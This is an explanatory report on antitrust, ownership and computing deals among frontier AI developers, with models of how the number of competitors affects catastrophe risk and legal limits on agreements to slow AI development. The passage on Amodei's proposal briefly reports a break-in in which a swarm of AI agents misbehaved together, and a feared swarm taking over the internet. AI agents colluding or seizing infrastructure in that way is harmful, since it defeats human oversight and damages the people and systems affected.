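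In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive deal to supply OpenAI's computing with a right of first refusal, which required OpenAI to offer it new computing work before going to a competitor. This let OpenAI build data centres with Oracle and SoftBank. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right, and a restructuring of OpenAI left Microsoft with about 27 percent of the company, counting shares that investors could still convert or claim. Microsoft thus had less contractual control over OpenAI as its ownership became more conventional. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

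Other deals combine shares with computing power from the start. In November 2024 Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic, which named Amazon's cloud business its primary training partner. Some of the money in a deal like this returns to the investor as payment for computing power. In an October 2025 deal, the customer got a right to shares in the supplier instead. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, gave OpenAI an option on about 10 percent of AMD's shares as part of a large chip order.

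A company can also hire a competitor's staff and license its technology, while the competitor continues to exist with fewer staff. Microsoft did this with the AI developer Inflection in 2024. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion in a deal with the chip start-up Groq. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* says Nvidia bought Groq, while Reuters describes a technology licence and the hiring of engineers.

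A partial deal gives a developer money and chips but leaves it independent, and the investor risks less than in a full acquisition. It can also be completed faster, which matters in a race. China took about a year to review Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and a developer that had to wait that long for computing power could fall a generation behind.

### What the authorities decided

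Authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI companies and large technology companies since late 2023, by the count of Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*. These are the main results:

| Deal | Authority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | UK | Outside merger control |
| | Germany | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft–Inflection | UK | Counted as a merger, then cleared |
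| | Germany | Below the national thresholds |
| | EU | Closed without a decision on the merits |
| | Brazil | Ordered a review although the deal was below the thresholds |
| Amazon–Anthropic | UK | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft–Mistral | UK and Brazil | Outside merger control |
| Google–Character.AI | Brazil | Outside merger control |
| Nvidia–Run:ai | EU | Reviewed after a referral from Italy, then cleared |
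| | Brazil | Outside merger control |

The British decision on OpenAI depended on how much Microsoft's control over the company had increased. UK law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and a controlling interest. A company that moves up a level creates a merger that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review. The CMA found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, which was too long ago to review. It could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained control in practice, and in March 2025 it decided that Microsoft hadn't.

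The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's recent funding from other investors and its freedom to use other suppliers. Microsoft had given up exclusive supply less than two months before the decision, while the CMA was still investigating. Vaithyanathan notes that this change was good for competition and also helped to keep the deal outside merger law. Microsoft already had the lower level of influence, so its later 27 percent stake would probably give the CMA a new case only if it amounted to control in practice.

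Germany's competition authority thought Microsoft might have gained influence over OpenAI in 2019, but OpenAI did too little business in Germany then for merger control to apply. Merger thresholds often depend on sales in the country, and an AI developer can become strategically important before it sells much anywhere. Similarly, the CMA didn't review Amazon's stake in Anthropic because Anthropic's British sales were too small.

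In the EU, whether the Commission can review a merger below its thresholds can depend on which country asks. Several countries asked it to examine the Inflection deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that a national authority can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. Italy has the power to call in small deals. It referred Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing AI chips, and the Commission accepted the referral even though the deal was below its own thresholds (Profit by Pakistan Today, *Nvidia's $700 million Run:ai acquisition faces EU antitrust scrutiny*, 2024). The Commission approved the purchase without conditions in December 2024.

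American law reaches further because an authority doesn't have to prove that the buyer gained control. The Clayton Act of 1914 covers the purchase of any part of a company's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts investors who hold shares purely as an investment and don't use them to reduce competition. The US government could challenge a minority stake in a frontier developer, but it would need evidence of likely harm to competition. A contract to rent chips isn't a purchase of shares, so this rule doesn't cover it.

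The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collected some of that evidence by ordering five companies in 2024 to hand over information about partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers. In a January 2025 report, its staff warned that the partnerships could affect who gets computing power and engineers, and make it harder for developers to switch suppliers. They also found that cloud companies could see sensitive information about their partners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, knowing a rival's progress helps firms hold each other back, so the same information that worries an antitrust authority could in principle help slow a race. The FTC staff did not decide whether anybody had broken the law.

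Merger law could cover more of these deals if legislators lowered the thresholds or let authorities add up a company's stakes and contracts. Vaithyanathan concedes that such a rule would also catch ordinary investments. The delay from a merger review would hurt a new developer most, because it has less money to operate on while it waits.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, announced in September 2026, is a conventional takeover, so the authorities don't have to argue about whether Nvidia will have control. Hugging Face hosts more than three million AI models, and 18 million developers use it, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Nvidia promises that nobody will need its chips to use the site. Critics reply that Nvidia could still make the site's models run best on its own hardware.

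By late October, officials at the US Department of Justice were asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The questions don't mean the department will sue. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

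Nvidia gave up its $40 billion attempt to buy the chip designer Arm in 2022, after authorities in the US, Britain and the EU raised concerns that it could cut rivals off from Arm's designs. The EU approved Nvidia's takeover of Mellanox without conditions in 2019, but China made Nvidia promise to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 China made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken its merger conditions. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Huang confirms Nvidia's 'nonpublic' deal with China* reports that Nvidia told investors the finding concerned its compliance with US export controls. Those controls forbid some sales to Chinese customers, which makes the supply promise hard to keep.

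Blocking the Hugging Face deal would protect a place where developers without their own sales channels can distribute models, but it would not change who owns the chips. It would affect the number of competitors more than the speed of the leaders.

### Monopoly law and gatekeeper rules

Antitrust law can also address how a company behaves once it is powerful. In the US, a monopoly is legal if a company won it with a better product, so the government has to show that it gained or kept its position by shutting out rivals. The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia's conduct since the Biden administration. According to NDTV, officials have looked at whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. That could be an abuse if it forced customers to take products they would otherwise have bought elsewhere.

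Such cases take years. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for rebates that it said kept computer makers from buying AMD's processors. The EU's highest court rejected that part of the case in 2024, after Nvidia had overtaken Intel. The OECD paper found no completed enforcement action on AI infrastructure anywhere as of late 2025.

Authorities can act faster with temporary orders. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp's business service for competing AI assistants while it investigated. That helps developers reach customers, but a similar order about computing power would be harder to write. If a cloud company has committed its chips to one developer for years, an authority can't give them to another without forcing the company to break a contract that may be lawful.

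The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that the Commission has designated, to prevent abuse. It doesn't regulate minority stakes or agreements to supply computing power. In November 2025 the Commission began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. Designation could make it easier for customers to switch clouds, but it wouldn't affect either company's stakes in AI developers.

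### Is the market tipping?

A market tips when a leader's advantage keeps growing until one company has nearly all the customers. In a natural monopoly this happens because one company can serve everybody more cheaply than two could. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering questions costs very little. A second company would have to spend another $1 billion to serve the same customers. If the two models were equally good, competition would push the price down towards the cost of answering a question, and neither company would recover its $1 billion. Investors who foresaw this wouldn't fund the second model.

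The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has features of this kind. They add that more users provide more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. They want the government to act before a monopoly forms, for example by regulating prices or providing a public alternative.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) answer that a competitor can wait about six months and then match the leader's model for much less money. They also point out that returns to computing power diminish. For example, if a model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power has an error only 12 percent higher. They argue that data from a large user base is less of an advantage now that developers make most of their progress through reinforcement learning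 in virtual environments that their own engineers build.

The claim that following is cheap depends on more than better algorithms. Epoch estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given capability to roughly a third each year. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model after six months would still cost about $580 million. For the claim to hold, followers must also be saving money in other ways, such as training on the answers of the leading models. If the leaders learn to prevent this, following will become more expensive.

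The measured lag between open and closed models supports Goldstein and Salib so far. In late 2024, Epoch estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones. Its more recent estimate is about four months. AISI found a similar lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The methods differ, so it is uncertain exactly how much the lag has shrunk, but it should have grown if the market were tipping.

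The lag has two weaknesses as a test. It is usually measured from a closed model's release, so it leaves out any time the developer spent using the model internally. It also measures capability, not sales. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, so a follower that arrives months later competes mostly for the remaining revenue. Followers probably hold down the price of older models much more than they threaten the leaders' sales of their newest ones.

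Goldstein and Salib also limit their argument to AI models, not chips and cloud computing, where the evidence of concentration is stronger. A fast follower still needs chips, and the five largest owners' share of computing power rose by eight percentage points in less than two years. But a large company can also reduce concentration at one step of the supply chain by expanding into it, as Google did when its TPUs made it a serious competitor to Nvidia.

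They also argue that some market power is useful because the hope of temporary monopoly profits gives firms a reason to innovate. In the race models, those same profits are the prize that makes developers hurry. If AI starts to do most AI research, a leader could improve its models faster than followers could copy them, and the past four-month lag of open-weight models would be a poor guide to how long its lead would last.

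## Whether more or fewer frontier developers is safer

Antitrust authorities usually want more competitors, because rivalry lowers prices and gives unhappy customers alternatives. Most mathematical models of the AI race suggest that extra competitors add to the danger. If the models are right, an authority that opens a cloud company's chips to newcomers could make AI cheaper and a disaster more likely. But the models differ on why the number of competitors matters, and they leave out most of what people fear about concentration.

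### Why a crowded race is usually riskier

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead over the second-best team allows. If capabilities are public and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, the average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. When μ and the enmity between teams are both 0.5, the risk of disaster is 67 percent with two teams, 75 percent with three and 80 percent with four.

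The effect can reverse if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a team that has beaten four rivals is less likely to be weak than a team that has beaten one. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. If capabilities are public, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10 to 22 percent.

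Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams didn't remember one another's capabilities. A court-ordered breakup of an AI company would be unlikely to meet that condition, because the engineers would still know what their former colleagues can do.

Gan also finds that risk rises with the number of developers. In his main scenario, two racing developers put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. Three developers put in 50 percent, and the risk is 75 percent. Four or five put in everything they don't need for safety research, and the risk is 81 percent.

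This result depends on Gan's assumption that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard is the same however many developers there are. Each of three developers therefore causes a third of it, and each of four causes a quarter. A newcomer makes each existing developer responsible for less of the danger, so each has less reason to slow down. Gan also assumes that the newcomer brings its own chips and takes none from the others.

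He then tries the opposite assumption, that each developer adds its own hazard. When a rival joins, existing developers still have as much reason to fear their own models. Beyond three developers, racing also becomes less attractive as more join, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize and the prize makes up a smaller share of its expected earnings. Each developer may therefore slow down when a rival joins, but more developers are creating danger.

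| Developers | Research share, total hazard constant | Risk | Research share, each adds its own hazard | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | About 34% | About 55% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | About 43% | About 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | About 34% | About 87% |

For the second assumption, Gan reports only that total risk rises from one developer to five. The approximate figures come from applying his formula and interpolating between his other results. Within the model, the first row is an argument for monopoly, because a single developer has nobody to race and chooses the pace that best protects its own profits.

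The number of developers also affects whether caution spreads. When one of two equal developers slows down a little, the other becomes the favourite and has less to gain from extra speed, so it slows down too. When one of four slows down, each of the others moves closer to an even chance of winning, where a head start is worth most. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize, relative to the value of each developer's other business, is larger than N(N − 2), where N is the number of developers. That threshold is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 8 for four. The prize in his main scenario is 3, so a small slowdown spreads between two developers, has no effect among three, and makes rivals speed up among four if they have room to.

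### When newcomers take chips from everyone else

A new developer has to compete with existing ones for chips and engineers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed and the risk of an existential catastrophe rises.

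When a market has enough firms, they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. As Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026), a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

The number of firms also determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. In this model, giving every firm more chips always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk, because each can do more safety work alongside its capability research. Above the critical market size, the extra chips increase the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of ordinary antitrust policy.

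*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, by Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), suggests that the number of rivals each developer has may matter less than how unevenly rivals are distributed. It simulates populations of developers that copy successful neighbours. About as many developers ignored safety whether each competed with four neighbours, eight or the whole population. Unsafe development became much rarer when a few developers had many rivals and most had only a few.

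This conflicts with the other models less than it seems to, because every race in the simulation has just two participants. An extra neighbour adds another two-way race without making any existing race more crowded. The simulated populations also had at least 100 members, while the American frontier has five developers. The result is more relevant to the many smaller companies that build on frontier models than to the leaders.

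### What can go wrong with one developer

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. If most hospitals and banks relied on one AI developer, a mistake by that developer could spread in the same way.

If each of four developers has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that all four fail is about 1 in 160,000, so a customer who can switch will almost always find one that works. But the chance that at least one fails is 18.5 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single developer. More developers are better if customers can escape a failure by switching, and worse if any one failure can harm everybody. Armstrong's and Gan's models contain only disasters that harm everybody, so they can't show the benefit of being able to switch.

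A backup developer is also less useful if its models fail at the same time as the ones they would replace. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that rival models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Breaking up developers would then protect customers less than breaking up the cloud providers or chip suppliers they share.

A monopolist is also less likely to lose customers who want a more reliable product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will make companies invest in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that they neglect catastrophic risks.

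A dominant developer might also capture its regulator, so that officials come to serve the company they supervise. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture, and the experts most often mentioned companies' influence over the policy agenda. A regulator that supervises several developers can compare them, and if one claims that a safeguard is impractical, the regulator may find that a rival already uses it. Competition reduces the danger of capture but does not remove it, because companies can still lobby together.

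Gan's common rule is free of lobbying by individual companies, but a law written under a monopolist's influence might allow whatever speed of development the monopolist wanted. That possibility weakens the case for reducing the number of developers and relying on regulation to control those that remain.

Outside scrutiny is also weaker when a few companies own most of the computing power. Marciniak notes that university researchers without industrial-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier models. Free cloud credits help, but they may steer research towards topics that suit the provider. The race models omit this effect because the developers in them already know how dangerous a given choice is. Splitting one developer into two would do little to help these researchers, who need chips and access to models.

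A final concern is the power a leading company could hold. Marciniak describes private governance, in which a company's contracts and technical choices set conditions that people can't negotiate. He sees the greatest danger when an important service is hard to replace, opaque and not subject to effective review. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* relays a more extreme warning, that a company with a decisive lead in superintelligent AI could turn economic dominance into political control. Armstrong's model would treat that company as a safe winner and give it a payoff of 1. The model can use enmity to represent how much rivals mind the company winning, but it includes no payoff for the public.

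Accounting for these omissions would mostly strengthen the case for having more developers. It wouldn't show that the race effect is small, and five reckless developers could do more harm than one powerful one. But the model can't justify creating a monopoly, because it leaves out private power.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Antitrust policy can change the price of computing power as well as the number of companies that buy it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

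p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here X_p and X_s are the computing power used for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that computing power is, while α and β measure how well each kind of work scales. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. In the main version of the model, s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance.

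If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the factor is 0.84, and odds of 4 to 1 fall to about 3.4 to 1. If θ is 0.5 instead, the factor is 1.19, and the odds rise to about 4.8 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β, which is also the condition for doubling both kinds of spending to reduce safety.

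An authority that lowers cloud prices by increasing competition would therefore improve safety in some conditions and harm it in others. Researchers have studied how safety scales with computing power much less than how performance does, so it is hard to know which conditions apply to frontier AI.

The effect of subsidising one developer depends on the size of the subsidy. A sufficiently large subsidy can make disaster almost impossible, because rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A moderate subsidy may increase the risk, because it makes the favoured developer more capable while its rivals are still close enough to respond by reducing their safety precautions.

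Even subsidising the more cautious developer can backfire. If caution means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer, because the subsidy reduces the pressure on it to cut corners, while the more cautious one won't cut many anyway. If caution means believing safety is hard to achieve, subsidising the more cautious developer is better when the two disagree greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, and they don't claim to have proved them.

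The subsidies in this model pay for computing power of any kind, so a developer can spend them on performance. Jensen and his co-authors suggest studying discounts available only to developers that commit to a certain level of safety. They also cite a 2021 study by Han and colleagues that compared rewards for safe development with taxes on unsafe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could hold back innovation too much.

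### What each remedy would change

Blocking a merger between two frontier developers preserves a competitor and, in most of the models, the pressure to move fast and neglect safety. Blocking it matters less if the company being acquired is far behind. If a cloud company with no frontier model of its own buys a developer, the number of racers stays the same, and the merger matters mainly because the buyer could favour its new subsidiary when allocating chips.

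Separating cloud providers from developers would prevent that favouritism. A 1906 American law barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. An authority could similarly make a cloud company sell its stakes in AI developers, or its own AI business. This wouldn't necessarily change the number of developers, but it could change how they treat one another.

Suppose a company owns a tenth of the developer just ahead of it and values that developer's success at a tenth of its own. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the company's enmity is then 0.9 instead of 1, and a developer leading by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of 0.22 instead of 0.20. Selling the stake would remove this small benefit. It might also stop the company from seeing its rival's progress, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests could make mutual restraint harder. But a developer that loses its part-owner's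 cheap chips may have to slow down.

A non-discrimination rule, the remedy most likely to add competitors, would require a cloud provider to rent chips to every developer on the same terms. The rule wouldn't create any chips, so at first a newcomer's chips would have to come from somebody else. It would also end special discounts, which Jensen and colleagues treat as subsidies. Ending a moderate discount might make the race safer, but ending one so large that nobody else could compete might restart a race that had almost stopped.

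The effect of public computing power depends on who uses it. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 advanced Nvidia chips, roughly a thousandth of Google's computing power. That is far too little to support a new frontier developer, but university researchers can use it to check developers' claims, which would increase outside scrutiny without adding a competitor. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

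A government could instead build a frontier-scale cluster and use it to run its own AI developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare in some environments, and UChicago Harris describes such an entrant as encouraging private competitors to be more careful. But the public developer would have to stay cautious, and a government that feared losing to a foreign rival might order it to race.

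### A fourth developer gets its chips

Suppose a cloud company owns one of three frontier developers and rents chips to the other two. An authority makes it sell its developer and offer chips to everyone on equal terms. A fourth company takes up the offer and reaches the frontier. Gan's main scenario gives a rough idea of how the risk might change:

| Assumption | Risk with three developers | Risk with four |
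|---|---|---|
| New chips for the fourth; total hazard constant | 75% | 81% |
| Four share the same chips; total hazard constant | 75% | About 79% |
| Each developer adds its own hazard | 75% | About 83% |
| A common rule limits speed; each adds its own hazard | 6% | Under 8% |

The second and fourth rows are calculations from his formulas. If four developers share the chips that three had before, each has a quarter fewer. If they kept the same research share, the takeoff period would last nearly 20 months instead of 18. But with a fourth developer in the race, they all raise their research share to the limit and finish in about 16 months.

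If each developer adds its own hazard, the risk is about 83 percent whether the chips are new or shared. Developers with fewer chips move a larger share of them from serving customers to research. They lose nothing by doing this in the model, but a real company would lose revenue, so sharing the chips would probably slow it down more than the table suggests.

A newcomer's effect also depends on how close it gets to the leader. In the public version of Armstrong's race, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. A newcomer that ends up only 0.1 behind the leader cuts that level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 percent, while one that ends up behind the runner-up changes neither. Opening up access to chips is therefore more dangerous when it helps a strong team catch the leader than when it helps companies that serve customers with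 older models.

The common rule makes by far the largest difference in the table. Once it limits every developer's speed, a fourth developer adds at most two percentage points of risk and gives the public an alternative supplier and another check on private power. A neutral cloud provider could help enforce the rule, because it knows how many chips each customer rents. An authority could require the provider to refuse chips to developers that exceed the limit or won't accept an audit.

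Breaking up control of computing power can slow a race if the chips go to outside researchers, a public developer that stays cautious, or companies already bound by a common rule, but it speeds up the race if it lets another company join with no limit on how fast it develops AI. A government that wants both more competition and less risk should impose the limit before it widens access to chips, because a fourth frontier developer would be difficult to remove afterwards.

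## Antitrust limits on agreements to slow down

Even selfish developers in Gan's model would want a common limit on speed, but no government has imposed one. American frontier developers could try to agree on a limit themselves, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may be violating the Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust law.

### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court reads the act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a developer that slows down on its own doesn't violate it, even if it does so because it has seen a rival slow down.

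Courts treat some agreements between companies as illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that such an agreement exists, the companies lose, and they can't defend it by showing that it did some good. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output as examples.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

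Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, courts usually treat a restriction more leniently if a legitimate joint project reasonably needs it. Two developers that build a safety test together may promise not to pass each other's secrets to their product teams, because otherwise neither would share anything. If they also promise not to train larger models until the test is ready, a court will ask why the test requires that. If the test doesn't require it, the second promise is a "naked" restraint, meaning that no joint project justifies it.

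Holland & Knight thinks the legality of an agreement to slow AI development would depend on which of the two standards a court applied, and that no safety argument is likely to justify a naked restriction on output. A court might hesitate to condemn such an agreement outright, because judges prefer to reserve that treatment for familiar kinds of agreement and have never ruled on one like this, but the agreement might also fail under the rule of reason.

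In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose ethics code banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court answered that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. It added that making exceptions for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act, and that only Congress could grant them.

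AI developers could argue that a safer model is a better product, which would count as a benefit to competition. That argument covers dangers to their customers, but much of the benefit of slower development would go to people who aren't customers, such as patients of a hospital that an attacker would otherwise have hacked. The rule of reason weighs effects on competition, so it mostly leaves out the hazard externality that the agreement is meant to reduce.

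An agreement to launch fewer models would harm customers by letting AI companies charge high prices for old ones for longer. Customers could sue for three times their losses. The government can also prosecute, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and prison sentences of up to ten years for its executives.

### From shared warnings to speed limits

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation ranging from joint testing to an agreed pause. Developers already do some of this. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed in March 2025 to share safety information. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year.

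The legal risk rises as an agreement moves closer to what companies compete on:

| Agreement | What an enforcer would ask | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Is it technical, or does it reveal prices, costs or product plans? | Low |
| Common test methods | Can outsiders use the tests? Can each company run others and act on its own results? | Low |
| Joint safety research | Does the project need every restriction in the contract? | Low to moderate |
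| Minimum standards for release | Who wrote them, whom do they exclude, and may a company do more? | Moderate; high if companies punish those that don't comply |
| Limits on the pace of development | Does the agreement do anything except hold back products? | High |

Threat information is easier for developers to share than test results. A developer can send its rivals the text that attackers used to hijack its agents without revealing when its next model will come out. But if OpenAI tells Anthropic how well an unreleased model scored, Anthropic learns about a weakness and also how soon it needs to launch a competitor. An independent evaluator could hold the results and pass on only what other developers need for safety.

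Joint research can slow development as a side effect. If several developers each put chips into a shared safety project, they have fewer left for making models more capable. A court would ask only whether the project needed that many chips. In Gan's model, though, having to do more safety research doesn't slow developers down.

A release standard can protect the public and also be used against a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this campaign. An enforcer would be similarly suspicious if the makers of closed AI models wrote a release standard that no downloadable model could meet. If cloud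 companies jointly refused to rent chips to anyone who ignored the standard, they would also risk a claim of organising a boycott.

An agreement to limit the pace of development raises the most serious antitrust questions. According to an analysis on Mondaq, which republishes articles by law firms, discussions of capabilities, release timing and training investment come close to violating antitrust law because they concern output and strategy. Developers would have to discuss all three to set a common pace.

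Developers that agreed to slow down would also have to share information that antitrust enforcers don't like competitors to exchange. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks the agencies to restore and expand a safe harbour from their 1996 health-care guidelines. That safe harbour covered surveys run by a third party using data more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25 percent. The five American frontier developers would barely meet the minimum. Anthropic also couldn't use an average from three months ago to check whether OpenAI was keeping to a limit, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can hold each other back only if they notice cheating quickly.

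### How carmakers' technical meetings became a cartel

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler took part but escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The case is the closest European precedent for AI companies that meet to discuss safety.

Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. A car that uses more AdBlue can run cleaner, but it needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. They agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks, how far a car should go between refills, and how much AdBlue it would use on average.

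The Commission found that the companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required and had assured one another that none of them would compete by doing so. This was the first cartel the Commission had punished solely for limiting "technical development", which EU law bans even when companies do not fix prices. It cut every fine by 20 percent because the case was new.

The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation. The companies could standardise the tank's filler opening, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and develop a software platform for dosing it. Their discussions about the tank itself were unlawful because each company learned from them how clean its rivals' cars would be.

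Suppose AI developers agree that every new model must pass a certain test for misuse. This safety standard is a minimum if each developer remains free to run harder tests and advertise the results. But if they also agree not to go further, because extra testing is expensive and customers might start to expect it, they are making the same mistake as the carmakers.

The comparison is weaker for a limit on speed, because the carmakers' agreement meant dirtier air for everyone, while slower AI development could make the public safer. But both kinds of agreement limit technical development, and the Commission would begin its analysis with that. EU law can exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction is indispensable, and enough competition remains. Developers would have to prove that their agreement meets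 all these conditions, which would be difficult if its purpose is to delay progress.

A joint research project can also lead to antitrust trouble. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. The carmakers had agreed in the 1950s to share patents on pollution controls, and the department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing and installing them. The companies settled without admitting that they had broken the law.

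### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the legal problem central to the AI debate on 12 September 2026 with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He says he changed his mind because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in showed how a swarm of agents can misbehave together. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

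Amodei doesn't want to stop training models. He wants developers to take enough time to make each one safe, and thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if they spent it on alignment. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
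3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Holland & Knight quotes a footnote of his that mentions "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the request as a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. Holland & Knight says these limits might cover the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

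The waiver would cover only cooperation on safety, but that would include the agreements in the last row of the table, which are the ones companies have most reason to fear.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation of all American frontier companies to voluntary coordination, because regulation would bind even those that refuse to cooperate. Since laws take time, he wanted companies to begin setting standards together before they passed, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. By November he was emphasizing legislation more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the second step as governments and industry governing the pace together, and proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

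### Why antitrust officials were unimpressed

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to Miller. Current and former antitrust officials were much less enthusiastic about the waiver. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, as quoted by Mondaq. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from new competitors.

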